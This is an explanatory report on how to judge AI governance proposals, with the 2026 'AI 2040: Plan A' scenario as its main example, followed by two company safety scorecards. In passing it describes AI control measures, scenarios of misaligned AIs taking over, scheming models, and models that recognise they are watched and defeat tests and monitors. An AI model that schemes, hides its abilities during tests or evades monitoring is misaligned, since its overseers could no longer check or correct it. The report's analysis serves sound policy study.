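# How to Judge the Credibility of Proposals for Governing Advanced AI

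## What are these proposals, and what does it mean to call one credible?

AI governance covers who may build the most capable AI systems, how fast, under what checks, and what happens when something goes wrong. Governments, AI companies, researchers and campaigners all publish recommendations on these questions, and any such recommendation counts here as a proposal. Many concern superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The leading companies are trying to build it. People who write proposals disagree about how soon it will arrive and how dangerous it would be, so they also disagree about how much anyone should give up to prepare for it.

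In a company safety policy, a developer describes what it will do as its models become more dangerous. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, lists levels of ability at which a model could do severe harm, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also describes the protections the company intends to have in place by the time a model reaches those levels. The company can change this policy itself. A statute gives developers less freedom. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state.

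International agreements would bind states, though most examples are sketches. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026) describes "GPU arms control", under which countries would limit the AI chips they hold or the new ones they acquire. It also describes a "CERN for AI", a single international project to develop the most advanced systems, with every other project kept substantially behind.

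Many proposals are lists of recommendations. The Washington think tank IFP, for instance, recommends that US agencies and Congress track sales of US chips, make sure that firms can build data centres in America, and use talks with China to prepare verification measures. A plan is narrower, a sequence of actions meant to lead to a stated outcome. Very few plans run from today to superintelligence. Of these, *AI 2040: Plan A* drew the most argument in 2026, and it is the main example in the rest of this report.

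### Some terms

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, even when nobody is watching or the system is more capable than its developers. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, supplied in practice by specialised chips in large data centres. People who design agreements are drawn to compute because chips are physical objects that few firms can make. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

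Heim (2025), of the research institute RAND, defines verification as checking that all parties follow agreed rules. For example, a state might want to check that its rival evaluates the risks of powerful models before releasing them widely. Developers' own reports are not enough to confirm this, and according to the United Nations brief, outside oversight is necessary even where the law requires self-reporting. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

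A comparator is whatever someone measures a proposal against, such as a rival plan, an ideal, or a minimum level of safety. One comparator is the baseline, which is what would probably happen if nobody adopted the proposal. In Plan A's baseline, superintelligence arrives in 2030, though critics dispute both that date and whether the baseline is the right comparator.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which superintelligence leads to human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Its successor, *AI 2040 Plan A*, came out on 9 July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) described it that day as a call for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists its six authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo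 Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo.

The text is a year-by-year story with more than a dozen technical supplements. AI grows more useful through 2027 and 2028 and dominates the 2028 US election, and the president in 2029 has to choose a course. In Plan A, the president offers China a joint regulatory regime and China accepts. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains why the authors think this is plausible. They argue that China has its own worries about AI moving too fast and, since it is behind, would benefit from an enforced tie.

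The agreement Alexander describes starts with the two governments taking joint control of the supply of new chips, locating existing ones, and moving all chips into data centres that each side's inspectors can audit, so that neither side has to trust the other. The authors estimate that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and sales records lead to the rest. Alexander says the monitoring equipment is a year or two from being ready. In the story, AI development stops for about six months in 2029 while the two countries set up the verification system.

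It then resumes under what the scenario calls total research transparency, which Kokotajlo explained in a July 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Companies publish what happens in the data centres where they train models, including the architectures and the alignment techniques. Data centres that serve customers stay private, and so do the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Executive summary*, an unofficial digest of the scenario, quotes its reasons for keeping the weights private: a secret project could build on published weights, and anyone could strip out their safeguards. Each country regulates its own companies, with no global regulator. It can see what other countries allow and argues with them case by case about anything it finds alarming.

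An odder provision covers what happens if the deal collapses. Chips accumulate during a slowdown, so the race would then restart with far more compute than before. The United States therefore puts its new data centres in Mongolia and China puts its own in Canada, where the other country can easily reach them. If the deal breaks down, each owner destroys its machines before the other side can seize them.

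In the mid-2030s, when AI matches top human experts in essentially every profession, the countries stop raising its capabilities. The safety case at this level depends on what researchers call control, not on alignment. The systems run in guarded data centres they cannot escape, AIs from other companies and countries watch them, and humans investigate anything suspicious. Vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment during the pause, which can continue indefinitely if they fail. In the story they succeed, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

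The "slowdown" is relative. The economy still grows by about 85% a year in the early 2030s, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, with a "citizen's dividend" supporting everyone else. Alexander gives three main reasons for not simply having the world stop. Treaties tend to lapse, as New START, the US–Russian nuclear arms treaty, did in 2026. The missing 1.5% of chips could feed a covert project for a decade or more. And training keeps getting cheaper, so dangerous systems might eventually need only hardware that is easy to hide.

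The scenario also contains shorter sketches of four other courses the president could take:

- Plan B, "fight China": the United States slows down somewhat to work on safety and holds China back by such means as sabotaging its AI projects.
- Plan C, "burn the lead": the United States spends its lead over China, a matter of months, on regulation and safety work, and slows no further than that lead allows.
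- Plan D, the default: AI companies race to automate their own research as fast as they can, in partnership with a government that wants to beat China.
- Plan S, "shut it all down": governments halt all progress in frontier capabilities for at least a few years, while existing models stay in use.

### Recommendation and forecast

*AI 2027* was a forecast. The AI Futures Project called its new scenario Plan A because it is "a recommendation, not a prediction", according to the announcement post, *AI 2040* (2026). The difference affects what counts as a mistake. If the 2030s pass without a US–China deal, a forecast of one was wrong, but a recommendation of one may still have been good advice.

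Plan A is harder to classify because its recommendations include dates and growth rates, which are forecasts. Alexander explains that Plan A assumes America makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as it really would, including trying to cheat. Plan A therefore assumes the American offer and predicts that China would accept it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo said readers should by default treat everything except the key recommendations as a prediction of what would happen if governments followed those recommendations. These conditional predictions can be wrong even if no one adopts the plan.

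Some details of the story differ from what Kokotajlo wants or expects. In the story, the United States pays a smaller dividend to foreigners than to its own citizens. Kokotajlo would prefer equal payments in the long run, and he called the gap a concession to reality. He also thinks events will probably move a bit faster than they do in the early chapters.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports that many people struggled to tell which parts of the scenario were aims and which were meant to be realistic. Richard Ngo, who had critiqued drafts of the scenario, made this complaint at length. Another reader, in *Plan A by AI 2040*, places the narrative about halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty. Kokotajlo accepts that the team could have been clearer. A supplement on the plan's assumptions is meant to separate the aims from the realistic parts.

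### Five meanings of "credible"

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, described his first reaction to Plan A in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. He felt that too many unlikely things had to go right, and he jumped from this to "therefore unrealistic". On reflection, he thought that the problem was very hard and that this was the best plan available. He had confused whether the plan was likely to work with whether there was a better one. The word "credible" makes this confusion easy because it can mean at least five things.

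Calling a proposal credible can mean that it is assessable, that is, precise enough for evidence or argument to show whether it is good or bad. Alexander complains that most suggestions about AI amount to "regulate a little more" or "regulate a little less", and it is hard to see what could count against such advice. Kokotajlo's suggested near-term rule, that AI companies devote 80% of their compute to customers and 20% to research, is specific enough for an engineer to dispute. Plan A also has a method for forcing precision, called "scenario scrutiny". A podcast from the legal-affairs site Lawfare explains it as testing a policy by spelling out how it might work in practice.

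"Credible" can also mean likely to work if carried out. People can examine this conditional claim separately from the politics. The AI Futures team does this in some of its tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments, companies and AIs. Those games begin with the United States and China having already informally agreed to something like Plan A. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that they go much better on average than games that begin with a race, though a few have ended horribly.

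A third meaning of "credible" is "likely to be adopted." Kokotajlo thinks research transparency is probably the part of Plan A least likely to happen, but he still recommends it. He was the team's strongest advocate for transparency, against co-authors who thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough.

The fourth thing people mean by calling a proposal credible is that it will be followed once adopted, which adoption alone doesn't guarantee. In one of the failed games, governments enforced a cruder version of the slowdown, with harsh limits on compute and no transparency. Alignment research made little progress. A couple of years in, a new US administration lifted the limits, companies raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over. Writers usually use "feasibility" to cover both adoption and faithful execution, but the two have different causes. A crisis may push a government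 into signing a deal but do little to hold its successor to it.

Finally, "credible" can mean sincere. People may doubt whether proposers want what they recommend or expect to gain from being heard to recommend it. The AI companies that called for slower development in 2026 while continuing to build faced this doubt, and a government would face it too. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before approaching China, partly because Chinese officials would take the offer more seriously from a country that had already made sacrifices. A sincere proposal may still have little chance of being adopted. Kokotajlo told Axios that a good course of action is worth recommending even to people who will probably ignore the advice.

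A proposal can be credible in one of these senses and much less so in another, as the estimates for Plan A show. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's co-authors, puts the chance of a great future at 95% if the world carries out Plan A well for ten years, and at 20% under Plan D. It also cites another co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly within its first ten years. According to 80,000 Hours, the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening at all. Multiplying that by the roughly 50% chance that a slowdown holds up gives a 2.5–10% chance that the world both adopts such a deal and keeps it in good order for a decade, though this is rough arithmetic on different people's guesses. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even given Plan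 A, which is gloomier than the 95% figure might suggest, but his estimate may not assume ten years of good execution.

On these estimates, Plan A is very likely to work if governments adopt it and stick to it, but they are unlikely to do so. Plan D is easier to adopt because it needs no treaty or new law, but it is much less likely to work. The co-author who gives Plan A 95% gives Plan D a 20% chance of ending well.

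## What must a proposal state before anyone can assess it?

People can put numbers on Plan A and Plan D, and argue about them, because the AI Futures Project described roughly what each plan would involve. Most proposals give less detail. To be assessable, a proposal must state eight things: the problem, the goal, who acts, what triggers the action, how the action produces the result, what the proposal assumes, what evidence would show failure, and what happens then. Each appears in at least one published set of criteria, though the people who wrote the criteria disagree about which matter most.

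### The problem, the goal and the actors

*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sets the least demanding standard. It aims to help policymakers analyse proposals without first deciding which one they like. It argues that a goal without means is "merely an aspiration", so a proposal must state at least its goal, what to govern, who governs and how.

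A proposal must also say which problem its goal addresses, because people with different worries can recommend the same measure. Two of the five American proposals that CSET analysed, both from 2023, involve outsiders checking models. In one, OpenAI described how it would protect humanity from catastrophic risks. In the other, three civil society groups wanted to change AI companies' incentives and enforce existing laws on discrimination, consumer protection and competition. Testers who show that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon have made progress on OpenAI's problem but not on discrimination.

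BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, defines a plan as a set of actions that answers "who does what, when, how and why?" The "why" covers both how an action serves the wider goal and why the actor would take it. BlueDot explicitly excludes sets of goals and lists of desirable characteristics.

That excludes the desirable features that Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn listed for policy on superintelligent AI. Their "vector field" approach maps the direction in which the special features of superintelligence push policy, whatever values one starts from. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that it neither specifies necessary conditions nor classifies the ways governance could fail. Directions are still useful for choosing a goal, since a socialist and a libertarian might accept the same one, but they don't specify how far to go.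 If the direction is "spread the gains more widely", for example, a government could follow it by paying each person a dollar.

A proposal should name an actor who can do the job and say who would take over if that actor no longer could. In 2023, OpenAI gave the work of aligning superintelligence to its Superalignment team, which has since disbanded. Readers of the plan at the time could not have known the team would disband, but they could have asked who would replace it.

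### Triggers and mechanisms

A proposal should state when its measures apply, because a developer can test a model during training, before its own staff start using it, or just before release, and each choice misses different dangers. According to Narayanan and colleagues, OpenAI's 2023 approach covered decisions about deployment but not earlier ones about training. It could therefore have missed a model that was already dangerous inside the company. BlueDot rightly includes the question of "when to govern". CSET's researchers consider timing important but left it out of their analysis because the proposals they read rarely discussed the order of measures.

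Triggers matter most for proposals to stop. Parikh's *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion* lists clear triggers among the conditions for a successful pause, such as a serious warning shot or agreed risk thresholds with agreed ways of measuring them. Parikh adds that progress has to be slow enough for society to react, but fast enough that people don't gradually get used to the danger. Writing down the threshold in advance helps when progress is gradual, because nobody then has to argue that a particular new model is the one that goes too far.

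The mechanism is the chain of causes from the action to the result. One way to check it is to imagine that the danger has arrived and ask what the policy would change. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* applies this test to legal liability for AI companies. In its scenario, a leading American company has an AI that speeds up its research fiftyfold, but it isn't sure whether the AI is aligned, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company may lose control of the AI if it carries on and gives up its lead if it stops, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to change that choice.

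Supporters of liability can answer that they were thinking of criminals misusing chatbots, a case where courts still function and damages still deter. The AI Futures Project accepts this answer. The two sides can then debate which danger is more likely, a better question than whether liability is good in general.

CSET asks three questions about any proposal: which risks matter and who should have primary oversight, who gets tasks and is able to play a role, and whether the proposal's tools would achieve its objectives. CSET found that most of the five proposals it examined relied on skilled AI talent and on established processes and frameworks, but they differed on which techniques reduce risk most effectively. There was therefore more agreement about what governance needs to get started than about what makes AI safer. The sample was small, and CSET chose the proposals partly because they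 recommended concrete actions, which excluded the vaguest ideas.

### Assumptions

CSET recommends starting by listing a proposal's assumptions. Parikh does this for five broad plans. Several of the assumptions concern "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

| Plan | What happens | Some of Parikh's conditions for success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dominance | The United States gets well ahead and deters others from dangerous development | A large lead, or AI that is easy to control; technical secrets that spread slowly; a leader that eventually shares the benefits |
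| Relinquishment | Major powers pause above a certain level of capability | Clear triggers; secret projects that are hard to run; a safe way out of the pause |
| Immunization | Society builds defences against harmful AI | Defences that improve faster than attacks; technology that spreads quickly; a gradual takeoff |
| Standardization | An international body inspects data centres and enforces common rules | Enforcement that survives a sudden advance by one country; no uncooperative country with a large lead |
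| Coproduction | Several powers build frontier AI together | Progress that depends on large investments; a shared project that is cheap enough to secure |

The dominance plan needs AI secrets to spread slowly, while the immunization plan works better when the technology spreads fast. If Chinese developers keep matching American models within months, that is evidence against dominance and possibly for immunization. Without stated conditions, supporters of any plan could cite the same news as evidence for it. Parikh's conditions are still loose, though, because several plans require security to be "relatively easy" and Parikh gives no measure of how easy it must be.

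In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wrote a plan for the case where very capable AI arrives soon. He starts with the minimum the plan must achieve. One requirement is that the first AI to speed up alignment research significantly isn't successfully scheming, or hiding its own goals from its developers. He then divides the measures into two layers. The first contains those he considers indispensable, such as keeping models' written reasoning faithful and readable by humans.

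Readers criticized two assumptions in Hobbhahn's plan. The first was that governments wouldn't react in time, which left the work to companies and researchers. Someone who expects a government to step in would write a rather different plan, with more effort on oversight and on preparing officials. The second was behind the word "indispensable". Read literally, the plan implied that catastrophe was very likely even if a developer kept its model's reasoning readable and monitored it, but skipped the other controls in the first layer. A sympathetic reader found this hard to believe.

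Rost sets six necessary conditions for any proposal to give an AI authority over people, and considers a proposal inadequate if it fails even one: legitimacy, accountability, the ability to correct or shut down the system, freedom from domination, limited scope, and resilience. It is easy to call too many things necessary, and Rost does so knowingly, admitting that existing unelected institutions, such as central banks and constitutional courts, don't fully meet all six. Anyone who calls a condition necessary should be able to describe what goes wrong without it.

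### Signs of failure, and what happens then

BlueDot's essential criteria, abbreviated as SAFE, are that a plan must be sufficient, action-orientated, feasible and encompassing. Its "nice to haves", abbreviated as CRISP, are that the plan is clear, robust, informed, specific and positive. "Robust" covers what happens when parts of the plan break, and "informed" includes being able to tell early on whether it is working.

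This order makes sense for someone writing a plan to save the world, but it is nearly backwards for someone judging a proposal. A clear proposal can still be insufficient or infeasible, and its clarity lets readers find that out. If its authors never state what failure would look like, they can explain away any result. BlueDot has a good test for "specific", which is that a plan should exclude some people who currently work on AI safety. If everyone's existing work already fits the plan, its authors haven't chosen anything.

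BlueDot's essential criteria rule out a lot of useful proposals. A "sufficient" plan leaves the world in a good state if everyone carries it out, which BlueDot thinks should cover at least misuse, authoritarianism and loss of control. An "encompassing" plan covers every actor worldwide until the danger is over. California's transparency law meets neither criterion, but it can still be assessed because its obligations are fairly definite. A narrow proposal should state what it leaves out. BlueDot also requires a plan to be "feasible", which it says generally excludes plans that require actors to go significantly against their own interests. CSET treats feasibility as something to estimate after the assumptions are stated. That order seems better, since a proposal's supporters may reasonably expect those interests to change.

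### Breadth

Some authors demand breadth as well as a fallback for each step. A plan has breadth if it can still work when some of its assumptions are false. The usual fault is a long chain of steps that each depend on a different condition, so that one false assumption makes the whole plan fail.

A plan's chance of success depends on whether it needs all of its measures to work or only one. Suppose three measures each fail 40% of the time, independently of one another. If any one of them is enough to prevent disaster, disaster happens only when all three fail, which is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of cases. If the plan needs all three to work, it succeeds in only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% of cases.

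The 6.4% figure depends heavily on the measures failing independently. If a single cause produces every failure, all three measures fail together 40% of the time, and the two backups add nothing. Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose something knocks out all three measures at once 20% of the time, and otherwise each fails independently 25% of the time. Each measure still fails in 40% of cases (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), but all three now fail together in about 21% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³), more than three times the independent figure. A backup chosen because it works in the cases where the first measure fails can instead bring the chance of all three failing below 6.4%.

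We learn little from counting a proposal's safeguards unless we also know what weaknesses they share. A model that can tell when people are watching could defeat testing before release, monitoring of its reasoning and questioning by outside auditors. Rost finds the same pattern in institutions. Courts, legislatures and regulators can check an authority fairly independently of one another while they roughly understand what it is doing. If the authority is a superintelligence whose reasoning nobody can follow, these checks start to fail together, because they all depend on human oversight. Google DeepMind's two lines of defence are better separated. It tries to train models that don't pursue the wrong goals, and to limit the damage from any model that does.

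CSET suggests that policymakers invest in conditions that many proposals assume, such as the availability of AI talent, because this keeps several options open. That is sensible, but a government that fails to recruit the talent loses all those options at once. CSET itself warns that a false common assumption could undermine entire frameworks.

Governments can test whether a policy would work in different futures by trying it against several scenarios. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK Government Office for Science, combines six major uncertainties about AI into five contrasting scenarios. These assume no new British government policy, so officials can add one and see what it would change. A policy that helps in only one scenario depends on that scenario's particular conditions. Because the scenarios overlap, the share in which a policy works is not an estimate of its chance of success.

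### Rewriting a vague proposal

"Test powerful models before release" is a popular recommendation that is hard to object to, mainly because it is so vague. The version below is specific enough to assess. Its details are invented, and someone with other priorities would choose different ones.

| Item | An assessable version |
| --- | --- |
| Problem | A developer might release a model that gives novices substantial help in making a biological weapon, without knowing that it does. |
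| Goal | No developer releases such a model in the United States unless its safeguards withstand a month of expert attempts to break them. |
| Who acts | Congress passes the law, a testing office in the Commerce Department runs the tests, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release. |
| Trigger | The developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and plans to release it within 60 days. |
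| Mechanism | The office gives laboratory planning tasks to 200 novices, half with the model and half with only a search engine. If the model's users do clearly better, release waits until the safeguards pass. |
| Assumptions | The tasks predict success in a real laboratory. The model doesn't hide its ability during tests. Dangerous models need at least 10²⁶ operations. |
| Evidence of failure | Within a year of release, outside experts get dangerous help from more than one in ten of the models that passed. |
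| What happens then | Developers restrict those models within a week, and the office stops approving releases until it has a better test. |

A biologist can now dispute the planning tasks, and a company can dispute the 60 days. Filling in the last row also exposes a flaw that readers can't see in the five-word version. If a developer has published its model's weights, anyone may have a copy, so restricting the model a week later achieves nothing. The office would therefore need a stricter test for such models before release.

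The rewrite is also much narrower than the original. It covers only biological weapons, and an AI that sabotages its own developer before release would not trigger it. BlueDot would judge it inadequate as a plan for that reason. Some people who support "testing before release" will find that they don't support this version, or that they were thinking of loss of control all along. This makes it harder to build a coalition, which may be one reason so many recommendations stay vague.

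### Plan A against the list

Plan A does well on most of the eight items but is weak on its assumptions and part of its mechanism. It states its problem and goal clearly, names the actors, describes the mechanisms in technical supplements, and sets out what each country should do with its data centres if the deal collapses. It also considers possible failures, such as China cheating aggressively or regulators approving flawed safety cases.

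Richard Ngo's complaint about Plan A's assumptions, titled "Selective Optimism", is that they blur aims and forecasts together. He describes the plan as an optimistic forecast that leaves out both the implausible and the undesirable. His main example is the handover of control to AIs in 2040. It is unclear whether this is the best outcome the authors can imagine or the most realistic of the good ones. Ngo would prefer a far slower handover, because he doubts that ordinary people could understand and consent to the change in the two years or so that the story allows. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the authors would also prefer a slower one. That rather supports Ngo's point, since few readers would guess this preference from a recommendation with 2040 in its title.

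Ngo thinks the confusion could also do harm. The story includes what it calls five centuries of progress in five years, and he doubts that even enthusiasts for fast AI development want that. If safety advocates appear to recommend that pace, anyone asking for something slower will look extreme.

Thomas Larsen, one of Plan A's authors, replied by pointing to the supplement on assumptions. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says some blurring is unavoidable in a scenario. The supplement is a fair answer for careful critics, who can check elements of the story against it. It helps others less, since most people who argue about Plan A won't read the scenario, let alone the supplement.

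Ngo suggested removing all dates after the deal, because the pace should depend on alignment research and on what citizens vote for. The main counterargument is that critics would mock a plan without dates. Replacing the dates with conditions might satisfy both sides. For example, "Hand over control once independent reviewers have accepted safety cases for five years running" is definite but doesn't commit anyone to 2040.

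Some political assumptions are harder to find. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement noticed that Plan A assumes American leaders will, by 2028, see AI as a race to superintelligence, inseparable from relations with China. Plan A also keeps the AI companies privately owned. The reader thinks a government with those beliefs would be more likely to nationalize them, and points out that the United States once banned alcohol. Whether or not that's right, Plan A's case for a deal depends on the first assumption, and much of its design depends on the second.

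Plan A gives little detail on how the United States and China would settle disputes over which kinds of AI training to allow, other than by threatening each other's data centres. In the story, countries ban a practice when most of them consider it unsafe, with each country's view weighted by its bargaining power.

A critic on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, objected that the deal is incomplete because it lacks a procedure for settling disputes. International agreements usually replace some bargaining with procedure, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is meant to do. A government would hesitate to let its rival cripple its economy if the only steps before that were shouting and threats. Nuclear deterrence can rely on radar to detect a missile launch, whereas this deal would rely on a verdict from experts who often disagree. The critic suspects that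 the procedure is missing because any version that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing. If other countries get votes, neither power will want them to hold the deciding one.

Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined a dispute. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset, and its model seems subtly smarter, though standard benchmarks don't show it. The American regulator has 200 staff and is also handling complaints about biased European models and a floating data centre that harms fish. By the time it has talked to India, companies elsewhere have copied the technique. Months later, tests suggest that the technique makes models more likely to scheme, and the president has to persuade other leaders, with threats if necessary, to give it up because of a higher test score. The commenter doubts that this process could slow algorithmic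 progress by more than a factor of two, and would rather control chips and the machines that make them.

The Plan A team responded to the objection about missing procedures by saying that they had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better scheme if someone proposed one. They argued that even without one, openness about research combined with each side's power to destroy the other's chips would be a considerable improvement on the present situation. That may be true, but a plan can be better than nothing and still lack necessary procedures. The team also says that regulators would ban only egregiously dangerous research and that the evidence would be public. This should make easy cases easier to decide, but the Indian model isn't an easy case.

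The missing piece is also important. A podcast host reports in the comments that Romeo Dean, a co-author, agreed that regulation is essential to slowing algorithmic progress because transparency may not slow it enough. If so, Plan A relies on states agreeing about regulation repeatedly and in time, and the largest of these agreements is the halt in the mid-2030s.

### Does detail make a plan more credible?

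Séb Krier, a critic of Plan A who has worked on AI policy for the British government, argues that scenarios fix some assumptions in place and mix description, prediction and recommendation. He adds that their detail can make them seem more coherent than they are. People tend to rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them, and vivid stories are easy to imagine. But each uncertain detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. A story with twenty independent details, each 90% likely, has about a 12% chance of coming true in full.

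The AI Futures Project acknowledged similar weaknesses in its earlier defence of writing scenarios. Writers can become more confident while staying confused about the parts they glossed over, and they can get too attached to one future. Readers also can't tell from a story which details are certain or important, since nobody writes "then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" in the middle of a narrative.

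Even so, the detail improved the plan in at least one case. The authors wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman AI programmer. While writing this out, they noticed that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which didn't exist. They added a crash programme to the story at an earlier point to develop it, and changed which policies they considered urgent. Someone who recommended only "an international pause with verification" could have missed the problem for years.

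Andy Masley, an early reviewer of Plan A, has no firm view on whether alignment is hard or whether AI can replace most human labour. When he took the plan's assumptions as given, he was surprised at how difficult it was to find holes in its conclusions. That is a reason to think the plan is internally consistent, but it doesn't show whether the assumptions are true.

The low odds of the full story matter less if the plan needs only a few of its details. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the authors, says that Plan A is reasonably robust to partial or poor implementation, and that verification and very strong transparency "suffices to go pretty far". If he is right, the plan could still work if most of the twenty details failed, and what matters is the chance of achieving those two core elements. Dean's comments about regulation give some reason to doubt that transparency can do that much.

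Detail makes a plan easier to attack, but some objections concern details it doesn't need. Krier found the idea of putting data centres in Mongolia and Canada absurd, and another critic did not believe Canadian voters would let China build thousands of them. A plan requiring only that each side's data centres be vulnerable to the other would have avoided both complaints. But if Canada refused, another country might agree, and the mechanism would work much as before. An objection to the way states settle disputes is more serious, because there is no alternative yet.

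## What do scorecards measure, and what do they miss?

A reader can check one plan by hand against a list of necessary details, but comparing a dozen company policies, or the AI rules of eight governments, requires a quicker method, usually a scorecard. The scorecard's makers choose criteria, decide how much each one counts, look for evidence, rate each item and add up the ratings.

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed an early scorecard in 2024 for the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. It had seven criteria, each graded from A to F, but they didn't apply it to any company. The criteria included broad qualities such as robustness. Two people can agree that a framework should be robust but disagree about what it would have to contain, so later scorers have mostly used longer lists of narrower criteria.

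### How a sentence becomes a score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the nonprofit SaferAI, scores 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. One criterion is that a framework should state the company's risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, for each kind of danger. A description in words is enough. Only the framework itself counts as evidence, not anything else the company has published.

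The raters then choose from seven scores between 0%, for no mention, and 100%, for the highest possible standard. Meta got 75% on this criterion because it describes the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area it covers, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI got 50% because it put numbers on misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but set no tolerance for losing control of an AI. Google DeepMind got 10% for mentioning "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. Someone who cares more about measurable promises might have scored xAI above Meta.

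The team weighted each criterion according to its own view of what matters for managing risk. The criteria fall into four dimensions that count equally: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them (with safeguards and security, for example), and governance. One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency. The team published its reasons for every score, with quotations, so a company that receives 10% can see which sentence led to that score.

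### What SaferAI found

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores compare companies with a standard adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues call this standard aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A score of 34% doesn't mean that Anthropic has done a third of what safety requires.

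The companies look better when compared with one another. The team estimates that a framework combining the best provisions from all 12 would score 51%, which it calls the "peer ceiling", and Anthropic scores two-thirds of that. The true ceiling is probably higher. For risk analysis and evaluation, the published ceiling is 28%, the same as OpenAI's score, but a combination of the best provisions should score more because other companies beat OpenAI on several criteria in that dimension. For example, G42, an Emirati company, got 90% for describing how secure its models must be at each level of capability, while OpenAI got 10%.

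The team calls risk analysis and evaluation the weakest dimension. That rests largely on the low ceiling, since the median there (17%) is about the same as for identifying risks (16%). The narrower findings are more informative:

- No company scored above 10% on having a process for discovering new kinds of risk.
- Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance overall, and none stated it as a probability of a given amount of harm.
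- The median score for assurance against loss of control was 6%, and the best was OpenAI's 30%.
- Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described anything like a chief risk officer.

The missing risk tolerances seem the most serious of these gaps for anyone outside the company. If a developer never says how much risk it accepts, critics can't show that its safeguards fall short of its own standard.

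### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Its July edition rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, including their records on safety incidents and how they treat whistleblowers. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the domains they knew about. They graded against descriptions of absolute performance to avoid just ranking the companies, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

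Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Grades were lowest for existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F. The grade is based on a company's strategy, its monitoring and control of models used internally, its safety research, and its support for outside researchers. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three, which scored higher only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. The D+ is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a company's plan, since a company could raise its grade by publishing more papers without knowing any better how it would control a superintelligence.

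In the previous edition, from December 2025, no company scored above a D for existential risk and five got an F, as The Independent reported. The same five got an F again in July, as did Mistral, which was new to the Index. The rise in the top grade from D to D+ may reflect real improvement, a new member of the panel, or experts weighing the indicators differently.

The two scorecards disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta. SaferAI's team gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the Index gives Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Broader scorecards also give credit for research and for reports on individual models. Both rankings could be right. SaferAI's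 is more useful to a regulator who wants to hold companies to their written promises, while an engineer deciding where to work would probably learn more from the Index.

### Scoring laws and bills

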